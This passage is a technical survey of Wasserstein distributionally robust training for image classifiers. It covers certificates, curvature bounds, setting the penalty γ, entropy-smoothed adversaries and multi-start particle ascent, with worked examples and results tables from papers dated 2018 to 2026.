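*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that even the first-order quantity, the largest factor by which a network can stretch distances, is NP-hard to compute exactly. The paper proposes two upper bounds, AutoLip and a refinement called SeqLip that is sometimes eight times tighter. Both are extremely large for image networks such as AlexNet, and the paper leaves open whether they are close to the true value. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) reports SeqLip bounds of 72,000 for a small MNIST network and 174 million for AlexNet, and no result for the larger VGG-16 after 48 hours.

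*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for two-layer ReLU networks under every p-norm. For three layers, even approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard. These results concern slopes, and ReLU networks have no finite curvature bound. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that bounding the curvature of smooth networks is generally at least as hard as bounding their slopes, and often harder.

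Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, accordingly describe the certificate of Sinha and colleagues as tractable only for small networks. Their alternative needs no curvature bound, only a bounded loss and its mean and variance. It covers distributions within a given Hellinger distance, which compares two distributions' probabilities at each point. If a classifier has a 5 per cent error rate, their formula bounds its error at 12.9 per cent for distributions within a Hellinger distance of 0.1. The method works for networks trained on the large image dataset ImageNet. It doesn't cover the adversary considered here, because moving each of finitely many images even slightly, to a point no image occupied before, puts the original and shifted distributions at the maximum Hellinger distance of 1.

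#### Hessian checks

Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate check, which is to compute the Hessian of the loss (the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the features) for each training example and test whether all its eigenvalues are below 2γ. In their main MNIST experiment, they report strong concavity for 98 per cent of the training data.

Passing this Hessian check shows that the inner objective curves downwards at the data point. But the ascent leaves that point, and the loss may curve upwards further along or have a higher peak elsewhere. The earlier loss |x| has zero second derivative everywhere except at the corner, so it passes the check for every γ > 0 unless an example sits exactly at zero. Yet for examples close enough to zero, the inner objective has two peaks. The check is therefore most misleading for networks with sharp corners.

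However, if the loss is at most M, a proof only needs to bound the curvature within a distance √((M − ℓ(x₀))/γ) of x₀, because the penalty for any longer move exceeds the possible gain in loss. With γ = 0.37, as in the MNIST experiment, and a possible gain of 5, this distance is 3.7, or 40 per cent of an average image's Euclidean norm. This region is much smaller than the whole space, but the Hessian at x₀ alone doesn't bound the curvature throughout it.

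### The size of the sampling error

The term ε_n(t) depends on covering numbers. A covering number is the fewest models needed so that every model in the class has losses close to those of at least one of them. When the model has d parameters and the loss varies with θ at a bounded rate, Sinha and colleagues reduce the main part of ε_n(t) to b₁√(dM/n), where b₁ is an unspecified numerical constant.

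With M = 1, MNIST's 60,000 training images and a network of 100,000 parameters, this is 1.3b₁. If b₁ is 1, the error term alone exceeds the highest possible loss. Reducing it to 0.01 would take a billion images. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit ε_n(t) from their certificate plots. They suggest that margin-based bounds might replace covering numbers.

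A held-out test set removes most of this error for a single trained model. If θ and γ are fixed before anyone looks at the test data, the surrogate values are independent draws, and the error bound doesn't need covering numbers. For a loss between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of at most M√(t/(2n)). With 10,000 test images and 99 per cent confidence, this bound is 0.015M. So sampling error need not prevent a useful certificate if the surrogate values are correct.

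### Statistical guarantees from 2024 to 2026

*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) proves a more modest guarantee without the added error term. For n large enough and any radius above α/√n, the worst loss around the training data is, with high probability, at least the ordinary population loss for every model in the class. The radius can therefore shrink like 1/√n, rather than at the slower n^(−1/m) rate required for the ball to contain the population. The result allows ReLUs and max-pooling, but requires a compact data space and a model class that is not too rich.

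The constant α can be very large because it grows like 1/λ_low², where λ_low is a positive number that Le and Malick can estimate for linear models but not for deep networks. For linear regression they prove that λ_low is at least 1/2. If it is exactly 1/2, α is at least 384, and a radius of 0.1 needs more than 14 million examples. For logistic regression their estimate of λ_low falls exponentially with the size of the data and the coefficients. The guarantee also becomes uninformative when the radius is too large, because the robust loss of some model then equals its highest possible loss. The theorem also requires a finite transport cost, which excludes an infinite cost for changing labels.

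The duality statement in Birrell and Shen (2026), *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, covers infinite transport costs, which fills the gap in the 2017 argument. Birrell and Shen compare the lowest achievable worst-case loss on the sample with that in the population at a fixed radius. For losses between 0 and β, the probability that one exceeds the other by 2D_n + s or more is at most exp(−2ns²/β²), where D_n measures the richness of the model class. With β = 1, n = 60,000 and s = 0.01, this bound is about 6 in a million, so the usefulness of the guarantee depends almost entirely on the size of D_n.

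They require a bound on the slope of the loss in the features but none on its curvature, so ReLU networks qualify. They also show that a model trained robustly on the sample is nearly optimal for the population. This assumes the learner has solved the robust problem, including every inner maximisation.

Kim and Kwon's generalisation bound depends on the dimension of the data distribution, which may be far below the number of pixels. If images lay close to a ten-dimensional surface, the bound would shrink roughly like n^(−1/10) instead of n^(−1/784), but that is still very slow.

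None of these three results makes φ_γ easier to compute. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) avoids computing it by starting from the largest rise in loss that moving any training example up to a given distance can cause. It plots this rise against the squared distance, and the lowest concave curve above the plot bounds the increase in the worst average loss. The bound holds even if the loss is discontinuous.

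In the first section's example of four points near a boundary, the closest point is 0.2 away, so the bound on the error rate rises linearly from 0 to 100 per cent as ρ goes from 0 to 0.04. At ρ = 0.01 the bound is 25 per cent, which is the true worst case. At ρ = 0.05 it is 100 per cent, while the true worst case is 50 per cent, because the bound treats every point as if it were as close to the boundary as the closest one.

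Chu also points out that the common first-order estimate, the average loss plus the radius times a norm of the gradients, is not an upper bound on the worst risk. In the regression example with a root-mean-square radius of 0.5, the estimate is 0.75 and the worst risk is 1.

For a deep network, finding the largest rise within a given distance is again a hard maximisation, so Chu replaces it with an adversarial score that combines bounds for the separate layers. In a regression experiment on real data, the score was tighter than a Lipschitz bound. Unlike a surrogate from incomplete ascent, it errs by overestimating the rise.

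## Setting γ, or fixing the radius instead, 2018 to 2025

A user can often estimate how far the data will move, for example that a sensor's readings are off by 0.1 in root mean square, but choosing γ is much harder. Sinha and colleagues used γ = 2 for their points in the plane. For MNIST they used 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image, or 0.37. The MNIST rule moves γ in the wrong direction when pixel values are rescaled. If they run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every squared distance becomes about 65,000 times as large, so γ has to fall by that factor to describe the same adversary, but the rule raises it by a factor of 255.

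The radius at a given γ also depends on the model. Sinha and colleagues used the same range of penalties to attack five MNIST networks, each trained by a different method. The average transport cost of the attacks differed by orders of magnitude between the networks and was lowest for the one trained with WRM.

The radius changes during training too. In the regression example from the first section, with ‖θ₀‖ = 1, noise variance 0.25 and uncorrelated features of unit variance, γ = 2 gives an achieved radius of 0.25 at the true coefficients θ₀. But if training starts from θ = 0 with γ = 2, the radius is initially 0, because the predictions don't depend on the features and the adversary gains nothing by moving them. The radius is 0.04 when θ reaches ½θ₀, and 0.11 at the end of training, where θ ≈ 0.82θ₀. To finish with a radius of 0.25, the learner needs γ ≈ 1.33.

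### Converting between γ and ρ

When γ is large, each example moves by about ∇ℓ(x₀)/(2γ), as the move formula showed, at a transport cost of ‖∇ℓ(x₀)‖²/(4γ²). Averaging over the data gives

ρ ≈ E‖∇ℓ‖²/(4γ²).

Let Υ = √(E‖∇ℓ‖²) be the root-mean-square gradient norm. Then

γ ≈ Υ/(2√ρ).

We can check this on the regression example at θ₀. The gradient of the squared error has length 2|r|‖θ‖, so Υ = 2√R‖θ‖ = 1. For ρ = 0.25 the conversion gives γ = 1, but the exact value is 2. This error is serious because the surrogate becomes infinite at γ = 1. The exact γ is ‖θ‖² + √R‖θ‖/√ρ, and the conversion omits the first term, which is half the curvature of the loss along θ. The omission matters less at smaller radii. For ρ = 0.0025 the conversion gives 10 and the exact value is 11, and at γ = 10 the adversary moves the data 0.056 in root mean square instead of 0.05.

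For a finished model, the user can find the right γ by bisection instead of approximating it, because the achieved radius never rises as γ rises. Bisection solves the inner problem for every example at each trial value, so it is too slow to repeat at every training update. For a smooth loss, bisection always works above the threshold, because each example has a single best destination that shifts continuously with γ. Below the threshold, the radius can jump past the target, as in the four-point example, where no γ makes the adversary stop at 0.03.

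### A trade-off that no γ removes

Even a user who finds the right γ has to give up some ordinary accuracy. For a fixed radius, Mehrabi and colleagues search among linear models for those where lowering either the ordinary risk or the worst-case risk would raise the other. They do this by minimising w times the ordinary risk plus the worst-case risk for every weight w ≥ 0. In the regression example with ρ = 0.25, these models are the multiples of θ₀ between 0.71θ₀ and θ₀.

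Training at a fixed γ also produces a multiple of θ₀ here. The table follows from the closed-form surrogate.

| γ in training | ‖θ‖ after training | Ordinary risk | Achieved radius ρ̂ | Worst risk at ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.253 | 0.013 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.281 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 1.33 | 0.71 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.402 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

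Lowering γ from infinity to 1.33 moves the learner along the trade-off curve, reducing worst-case risk and increasing ordinary risk. Below 1.33, both risks rise. At γ = 2, the learner gets 87 per cent of the possible reduction in worst-case risk with only 37 per cent of the increase in ordinary risk, so a user who is unsure of the radius may do well to choose a γ somewhat too high. No linear model, however it is trained, has both an ordinary risk of 0.25 and a worst-case risk of 0.87.

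Mehrabi and colleagues also find that the trade-off disappears for linear classifiers of two Gaussian classes when the adversary's changes to the data are measured by Euclidean distance. In the simplest case, the features within each class are uncorrelated and have equal variance. An example's signed distance to the boundary then has the same spread for every direction of θ, so the direction with the largest mean distance gives the fewest errors with or without an adversary. They find a trade-off again for two-layer networks with random first-layer weights, though they compute the worst-case risk there only to first order in the radius.

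### Adjusting the multiplier during training

*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) fixes a budget and lets the multiplier, written λ instead of γ, change as the model does. It also changes the cost, in order to cover some popular forms of pointwise training whose loss compares the prediction on the moved image with the prediction on the original. TRADES, for example, adds the divergence between these two predictions to the ordinary loss. WRM's loss depends only on the moved image, so it cannot include such a term.

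Bui and colleagues therefore represent each example as a triple (x, x, y) with two copies of the features. The adversary turns it into (x′, x″, y′) at a cost of

c_x(x, x′) + ∞·c_x(x, x″) + ∞·1{y ≠ y′}.

The first copy can move, while the second copy and the label cannot. The loss can then compare x′ with x.

For c_x they first consider an ordinary distance that becomes infinite beyond ε, with an average budget of ε. They prove that robust training with this cost is the same as pointwise training. Every permitted move costs at most ε, so the average can never exceed the budget. The budget has no effect, and the best multiplier is zero. Since this leaves nothing to adjust, their algorithm uses a softened cost, which equals the distance up to ε and

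ε + (distance − ε)/τ

beyond it. With τ = 0.1, each further unit of distance costs ten times as much as before. Like the unsquared distance, this cost cannot guarantee an inner problem with a single peak, however high γ is.

After each batch, they update the multiplier by

γ ← γ − η(ε − average softened cost of the moves),

where η is a step size. If the adversary spends less than the budget, γ falls and the next moves are longer. This is gradient descent on the dual objective, γε plus the average surrogate. A small rise in γ increases the first term at rate ε and, by Danskin's theorem, lowers the second at a rate equal to the average cost. The same rule works with the squared cost. In the regression example at θ₀, with ρ = 0.25 and η = 1, an adversary at γ = 3 spends 0.063, so γ falls to 2.81. At γ = 1.5 it spends 1, and γ rises to 2.25. Repeated updates from either side approach the correct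 value of 2.

Bui and colleagues argue that WRM, with its fixed multiplier γ, can use only local information about each example, while their adversary also uses global information. Their adversary does use global information to set γ, but once γ is set, each example's best move depends only on that example and γ, exactly as in WRM. The benefit of updating γ is control over the average transport cost, but that control depends on the attack, because the update uses the moves that gradient ascent finds. If ascent stops before reaching better, more distant moves, γ ends up too low.

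Their experiments compare three pointwise methods with versions that use the learned multiplier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacks can change each pixel by at most 8/255. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, accuracy rose from 42.5 to 44.8 per cent for plain adversarial training and from 49.1 to 49.9 for TRADES. Each figure comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, although the error in the difference is smaller if both models faced the same images. On the full test set, with a larger network, Bui and colleagues report gains of 0.5 to 0.9 points.

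Some gains were very large when the attack was stronger than those used in training. On MNIST, with training at ε = 0.3 and an attack at 0.4, accuracy for TRADES rose from 0.6 to 94.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with an attack at twice the training budget, the corresponding rise was from 18.9 to 20.7 per cent.

Some of the improvement may come from a larger budget. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, 78 per cent of the pixel changes exceeded ε, though none by more than a tenth. The average largest change per image was 0.034, compared with 0.031 in pointwise training. ε is therefore a target rather than a limit, and a pointwise baseline trained at 0.034 would be a fairer comparison. Bui and colleagues also tried WRM and report that it did not seem to perform reasonably. Since WRM also uses a different cost, this result does not isolate the effect of fixing γ.

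### Expanding the worst loss in the radius

Another approach keeps the radius and removes γ. In *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) derived formulas for how the worst-case value and the best parameters change when the radius grows slightly from zero. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied the formula for the worst-case value to image classifiers.

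For the squared Euclidean cost, suppose the adversary displaces each example by Δ, with E‖Δ‖² ≤ ρ. To first order, the average loss rises by E[∇ℓ·Δ]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most Υ√ρ, and the adversary reaches that value with Δ = √ρ∇ℓ/Υ. So

worst average loss ≈ ordinary average loss + √ρ·Υ.

Duality gives the same conversion as the one derived above. The surrogate is roughly the loss plus ‖∇ℓ‖²/(4γ), and the γ that minimises γρ + Υ²/(4γ) is Υ/(2√ρ). A learner who recomputes Υ whenever the model changes in effect resets γ each time.

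#### Where the expansion fails

If the loss has curvature bound L, its linear approximation is wrong by at most L‖Δ‖²/2 for each example, so the estimate of the worst loss is wrong by at most Lρ/2. In linear regression the error equals this bound. It is 0.0025 at ρ = 0.0025 and 0.25 at ρ = 0.25, which is the gap noted earlier.

The possible error reaches half the first-order term when √ρ = Υ/L. At that radius the conversion gives γ = L/2, the concavity threshold. The expansion is therefore reliable over roughly the same range of radii as WRM's guarantees and does not extend them to large budgets. Adding Lρ/2 to the estimate gives a valid upper bound, but the user must know L to compute it.

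Bai and colleagues assume only a bound on the slope of the loss, so their theorem covers ReLU networks. Because this assumption is weak, the theorem gives no rate at which the error shrinks. Suppose the loss is max(0, x) and every example is at −0.01. The gradient is zero, so the estimate is zero at every radius. But at a root-mean-square radius of 0.1, the adversary can move all the examples to 0.09 and raise the average loss to 0.09. The theorem still holds because it concerns the limit of small radii, here those below 0.01.

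*Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) extends the expansion to second and higher orders and uses it to give neural-network solvers a better starting point. For a smooth loss and squared Euclidean cost, the second-order term is ½ρC, where C is the average of ∇ℓ·H∇ℓ divided by Υ² and H is the Hessian. Since γ is the slope of the worst loss in ρ, the conversion becomes

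γ ≈ Υ/(2√ρ) + C/2.

In linear regression, C = 2‖θ‖², which supplies the missing term and makes the conversion exact. Computing C for a network takes only a few extra gradient evaluations, because H appears only in its product with a vector.

#### Attacks at a stated radius

Bai and colleagues (2023) also turn the best displacement into an attack that takes many small steps and pulls the moves back whenever they exceed the shared budget. They ran it on leading networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. One setting, with Euclidean distance and a root-mean-square radius of ½, is the covariate-shift adversary with ρ = 0.25.

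The choice of loss mattered a great deal. Pointwise attacks at a Euclidean distance of ½ left an average accuracy of 75.8 per cent. The Wasserstein attack left 74.6 per cent with cross-entropy, but 61.7 per cent with a loss that is zero for every misclassified image. For attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel, the cross-entropy version seemed weaker than the pointwise attack, leaving 61.3 per cent compared with 57.7, though in theory the Wasserstein adversary is at least as strong. The cross-entropy attack uses part of its perturbation budget on images that are already misclassified. An evaluation that attacks cross-entropy can therefore greatly understate how much accuracy an adversary could remove at the stated radius.

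In the same paper, Bai and colleagues estimate accuracy under attack without running an attack. If misclassified images have an average loss of 2.2 and correctly classified ones 0.2, each newly misclassified image should add about 2 to the total loss. A rise of 0.1 in the average loss then corresponds to a fall in accuracy of at most 5 points. They calculate the rise from the first-order expansion. For 100 images and a common architecture, this takes about half a second, compared with 400 seconds for AutoAttack. But the estimate is a lower bound on accuracy only as the radius goes to zero. At 8/255 per pixel, it was higher than some networks' accuracy under actual pointwise attacks, so it was not a valid lower bound for those networks. They warn against using their results beyond small attacks.

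#### Training at a stated radius

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, object that WRM's fixed multiplier may be optimal for some budget but might not be near optimal for the one the user wants. Their method re-estimates Υ before every batch, using a tenth of the training set. It then sets the batch's root-mean-square budget to √ρ·Υ_B/Υ, where Υ_B is the batch's root-mean-square gradient norm, so a batch with gradients twice as large as usual gets twice the displacement. If the model did not change between batches, the squared budgets would average to ρ over the training set.

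They used this to fine-tune five robust networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 20 epochs. They measured distance by the largest pixel change and set the radius to 8/255. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| Network | No attack | Pointwise attack | Wasserstein attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra data | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| 2024 network, no extra data | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
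| 2020 network, extra images | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| First 2023 network, 20 million synthetic images | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| Second 2023 network, 20 million synthetic images | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

All five networks improved against the Wasserstein adversary but lost ordinary accuracy. The three that had been trained on extra data also lost pointwise robustness, perhaps because the fine-tuning used only the original images. These are the best results from several configurations, and in one configuration the first 2023 network's accuracy under the Wasserstein attack fell from 53 to 19 per cent. The test attack is of the same kind as the training attack, so a stronger attack might reduce accuracy further.

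The sensitivity Υ fluctuated considerably during fine-tuning, so by the conversion, the γ that matches a fixed radius would fluctuate too. Bai and colleagues tried averaging Υ over successive batches and concluded that using the latest estimate always works better. Their results for the TRADES network include an exception, where averaging gave 47.9 per cent and the latest estimate gave 45.2 per cent.

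### Robust overfitting

The radius limits how far the adversary can move the training data, but it does not separately account for the difference between the training sample and the population. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, link this omission to robust overfitting, in which test accuracy under attack peaks during training and then declines. They found that the learned-multiplier method of Bui and colleagues overfits almost as badly as pointwise training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack fell from 53.2 per cent at the peak to 46.6 at the end of training, compared with a fall from 52.9 to 45.2 for pointwise training.

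Their adversary first moves the data within a Wasserstein radius ε, then replaces the result with any distribution within a Kullback–Leibler budget b. (They call this budget γ, but it is unrelated to the penalty.) On a finite batch, the second step gives more weight to the moved examples with high losses. With two examples and b = 0.1, the weight of the higher-loss example rises from 50 to 71 per cent.

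Liu and colleagues prove that the worst loss over this larger set bounds the population loss for every model at once, with probability at least

1 − e^(−bn)(4/s)^m.

Here s is ε divided by one plus the diameter of the data space, when the distance is unsquared, and m is the number of balls of radius s needed to cover that space. The guarantee requires bn to exceed m log(4/s), but does not require a bounded slope or bounded curvature. Their main experiments use n = 50,000, b = 0.1 and ε = 8/255. If we take the diameter to be 1, the full range of a pixel, then s is 4/255, or about 0.016, and the probability is positive only if m is below about 900.

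No set of 900 such balls could plausibly cover all photographs. Liu and colleagues respond to the general worry by noting that images have a low intrinsic dimension, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But covering even a 26-dimensional cube of side 1 takes about 10³⁹ balls of this size. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for these networks, and the evidence for the method is its measured accuracy.

The plain method in the table comes from Bui and colleagues. The attack changes each pixel by at most 8/255. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over three runs.

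| Data and network | Method | No attack | Under attack, best epoch | Under attack, final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Plain | 83.9 | 53.2 | 46.6 |
| | With reweighting | 83.3 | 52.0 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Plain | 56.2 | 29.4 | 22.1 |
| | With reweighting | 56.7 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Plain | 86.0 | 55.8 | 49.0 |
| | With reweighting | 84.5 | 53.9 | 51.3 |

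Reweighting adds 1.0 to 2.3 points at the final epoch but lowers the peak by 0.4 to 2.0 points. A user who can monitor accuracy under attack on held-out data and stop near the peak would do better with the plain method. Liu and colleagues choose the best epoch using the test set, which slightly inflates the peaks for both methods. A larger b reduces overfitting further but also lowers ordinary accuracy, which fell from 84.8 to 80.4 per cent when b was raised from 0 to 0.2.

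### A radius, a bound or better accuracy

The approaches differ in what the user can claim about the finished model.

| Approach | Stated radius | Valid bound on the worst loss | Reported effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRM, fixed γ | No, the user measures it afterwards | Yes, if γ is above the threshold | According to Sinha and colleagues, at least as good as earlier methods when the attacks are too small to see |
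| Learned multiplier | Approximately, as a target | No | 0.5 to 0.9 points better under AutoAttack on a large network |
| First-order expansion | Yes | Only with an added curvature term | 1 to 10 points better under a Wasserstein attack, 1 to 4 worse without attack |
| Transport and reweighting | Approximately, as a target | In theory, but not with realistic amounts of image data | 1 to 2 points better at the final epoch, lower peak |

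The certificate of Sinha and colleagues holds for any model, so a user who wants both a stated radius and a valid bound can train by any of these methods and certify afterwards. To certify, the user chooses ρ and then minimises, over γ above L/2, the sum of γρ and the average surrogate on held-out data. This sum is convex in γ, so the search is easy, and every value it compares is reliable.

If the best γ is below the threshold of L/2, the user has to set γ to L/2, and the bound then rises by L/2 for every further unit of ρ. In the earlier cosine example, with the data at the bottom of the trough, the bound is −1 + ρ/2. At ρ = 1 it is −0.5, and the true worst loss is −0.54. At ρ = 6.74 it is 2.37, although the loss never exceeds 1. A tighter bound at that radius requires a lower γ, which in turn requires an attack that finds the highest of several peaks.

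## Finding strong adversaries when γ is small, 2018 to 2026

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues (2026) argue that the condition that makes WRM tractable also undermines its robustness. If γ is above L/2, the penalty for large moves is so high that the adversarial points stay close to the training examples, and robust training approaches ordinary training.

How serious this criticism is depends on the true L. If the loss has slope at most G, each example moves at most G/(2γ), as before, and its surrogate loss exceeds its ordinary loss by at most G²/(4γ). If G is 10 and γ is above 262,000, as the curvature bound for the earlier ten-layer network requires, no example moves more than 0.00002 and the adversary raises the average loss by at most 0.0001. If the true L were 100, a γ just above 50 would be enough, and these limits would be 0.1 and 0.5.

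Sinha and colleagues can fairly reply that they claimed only small to moderate robustness, as the word "some" in their title indicates. The criticism also applies more to their guarantee than to their algorithm, because a user can run the same gradient ascent at any γ. When γ is below the threshold, the ascent may stop at a poor local maximum, so the computed certificate may be invalid. The work described in this section tries to find better maxima.

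### Smoothing the adversary with entropy

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, avoid the search for a single best destination by adding an entropy term to the transport cost. The Sinkhorn distance between two distributions is the smallest value, over all couplings, of

average transport cost + ν · relative entropy of the coupling.

Here ν is a weight, and the relative entropy compares the coupling with a reference in which the destination does not depend on the starting point. If the reference spreads destinations continuously over the feature space, a coupling that sends a data point to a single point has infinite relative entropy, so the adversary must spread out each data point's mass.

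With a penalty γ on this distance, the best way to spread the mass from x₀ has a density proportional to

exp[(ℓ(x) − γ‖x − x₀‖²)/(γν)].

Most of the mass lies near the high peaks of the inner objective, with some around the lower ones. A soft maximum replaces the surrogate φ_γ. It equals γν times the logarithm of the integral of this exponential and approaches φ_γ as ν goes to zero.

In the cosine example at γ = 0.1, with the data point at the bottom of the trough, ν = 1 gives two humps centred near the maxima at ±2.6, each with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The average loss is 0.80, compared with 0.85 at the maxima themselves. Subtracting the transport cost leaves the adversary with 0.13 instead of 0.18. This weakening of the adversary is the first bias that smoothing introduces, and it grows with ν.

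Wang and colleagues see the spreading as an advantage in itself. For a finite data set, the ordinary Wasserstein adversary typically chooses a distribution on finitely many points, which is implausible if the real data vary continuously, while the Sinkhorn adversary chooses a continuous distribution. *A Data-Driven Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (2022) also treats the entropy weight as a measure of how smooth the worst case is.

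#### Estimating the soft maximum

The soft maximum does not require concavity, but it does require an integral over the whole feature space. One can estimate it by drawing points from a normal distribution around x₀ with variance ν/2 in each coordinate, averaging exp(ℓ/(γν)) over the draws, and taking γν times the logarithm. (This differs from the integral above by a constant.)

The average is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low in expectation because the logarithm is concave. In the cosine example with ν = 1, the correct value is about 0.17, but an estimate from 16 draws is typically around −0.4 because only about one draw in a thousand lands within 0.3 of either maximum. More draws reduce the error but require more computation.

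The same problem affects the gradients used in training. Wang and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that works with biased gradients and balances their bias against their variability. They prove that finding a solution within δ of the best takes roughly 1/δ² samples, nearly as few as ordinary training. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, points out that such analyses often assume a bounded loss, and that they yield the worst-case distribution only indirectly. The paper's method samples that distribution while training the model.

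#### Sampling with noisy ascent

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also sample the worst case directly. They start several particles at x₀ and repeatedly update each one by

x ← x + η∇[ℓ(x) − γ‖x − x₀‖²] + √(2ηγν)·ξ,

where η is the step size and ξ is fresh standard normal noise. The learner then takes a step on the average loss gradient at the final positions. With ν = 0, this is the ascent in WRM. With ν > 0, the noise can push a particle out of the trough in the cosine example, where plain ascent never moves. (Xu and Zhu print the target density with ν where γν belongs, but their update has the right amount of noise.)

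Noise may take a very long time to move a particle from one peak to another. Xu and Zhu therefore add a birth–death step, based on the Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao geometry. Particles with a below-average inner objective tend to disappear, and copies of better ones replace them. *Multi-Objective Optimization via Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow* (2023) describes this as teleporting mass instead of moving it along a path. But a copy can appear only where another particle already is, so at least one particle must first reach each good peak by ordinary steps.

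ν is hard to choose in high dimensions. If the loss is flat, the sampled points are normally distributed around x₀ with a mean squared distance of mν/2, where m is the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so keeping the root-mean-square distance below 0.5 requires ν below about 0.00016. At γ = 30, γν is then about 0.005, and the probability of crossing a dip of 0.1 in the inner objective carries a factor of roughly exp(−20), or about one in a billion. Noise that leaves the image nearly intact may therefore be too weak to move it between peaks.

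### The adversary as a map

The methods so far treat each data point separately. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues instead describe the adversary by a map T that sends every starting point x to a destination T(x). The adversary chooses T to maximise

average over the data of ℓ(T(x)) − γ‖T(x) − x‖².

This is the same problem as before, because the best T sends each point to a maximiser of its own inner objective. But if we look at all the destinations together, we find a property they must share.

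Take two examples x₁ and x₂ with the same label, and suppose T is optimal. Since x₁ could have gone to T(x₂) instead,

ℓ(T(x₁)) − γ‖T(x₁) − x₁‖² ≥ ℓ(T(x₂)) − γ‖T(x₂) − x₁‖².

The same inequality holds with the two examples exchanged. When we add the two inequalities, both losses appear on each side and cancel, so the total transport cost under T is no higher than it would be if the examples swapped destinations. The argument works for any number of examples and any reassignment. A map with this property is called cyclically monotone.

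The Monge gap of a map is its average transport cost minus the lowest average cost of reaching the same set of destinations. A plan with that lowest cost would produce the same average loss, so the map's penalised loss is below the best possible value by at least γ times the Monge gap.

#### Two particles that should swap

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show that plain gradient ascent can violate cyclical monotonicity in two dimensions. They set γ to 3 and use a loss with two elongated hills, one of height 200 centred at (6, 2) and one of height 500 centred at (−6, −2). An example that starts at (−1, 1) climbs the lower hill and stops at (2.17, 1.98), while one that starts at (1, −1) climbs the higher hill and stops at (−3.96, −2.00). Each example ends up on the side where the other started.

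The average squared distance moved is 18.3, and swapping the two destinations would reduce it to 14.0. The Monge gap is 4.3, so the adversary loses at least 3·4.3 ≈ 13. The table compares this loss with what the adversary could gain in other ways.

| What the adversary does | Average penalised loss |
|---|---|
| Plain ascent from each example | 259 |
| Same two destinations, swapped | 272 |
| Both examples sent to the point on the higher hill | 404 |
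| Further ascent from there | 405 |

Removing the Monge gap recovers only 9 per cent of the shortfall. Sending both examples to the higher hill, which changes the set of destinations, recovers nearly all the rest.

A very weak adversary can also have a zero Monge gap. For example, an adversary that leaves every example in place wastes no transport. In one dimension, plain ascent with small enough steps is always cyclically monotone, because if two particles met, the penalty would pull them apart in their original order. Yet in the cosine example, this method misses both maxima at γ = 0.1.

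Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also turn the two-hill example into a training problem in which plain ascent produces a zero training gradient at a suboptimal starting model, so the learner never moves. They choose a constant in the loss to make the gradient vanish exactly, so the example proves that such a stall is possible but gives little evidence of how often one occurs.

#### Why the labels matter

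The cancellation in the proof requires both examples to have the same loss function, and hence the same label. The 2026 paper treats the label as another coordinate that the adversary may move at a finite cost. A covariate-shift adversary cannot change labels, so its best moves are cyclically monotone within each class but not necessarily between classes.

Logistic regression with one feature, a coefficient of 1 and γ = 0.5 gives a counterexample. An example of class A starts at −0.1 and one of class B at 0.1, with the decision boundary at 0. Since γ is well above the threshold of 0.125, each example has a single best destination. The class A example moves to 0.53 and the class B example to −0.53, so they cross. Swapping their destinations would lower the transport cost, but it would also put both examples on their correct sides and lower the loss by more.

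A monotone map that ignores labels must keep the two examples in their original order. At best, it moves both to the boundary, which gives an average penalised loss of 0.69 instead of 0.79. Requiring one monotone map for all classes can therefore weaken the adversary.

### Ascent with shared starting points

The table for the two hills suggests a simple improvement, which is to let each example use the destinations that other examples have found. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call this multi-start particle ascent. For a batch of B examples, it works as follows:

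1. Start with one candidate point at each example.
2. Evaluate each example's inner objective at all B candidates, and move the example's candidate to the best one.
3. Take K steps of gradient ascent from each new position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for R rounds, then reassign once more.

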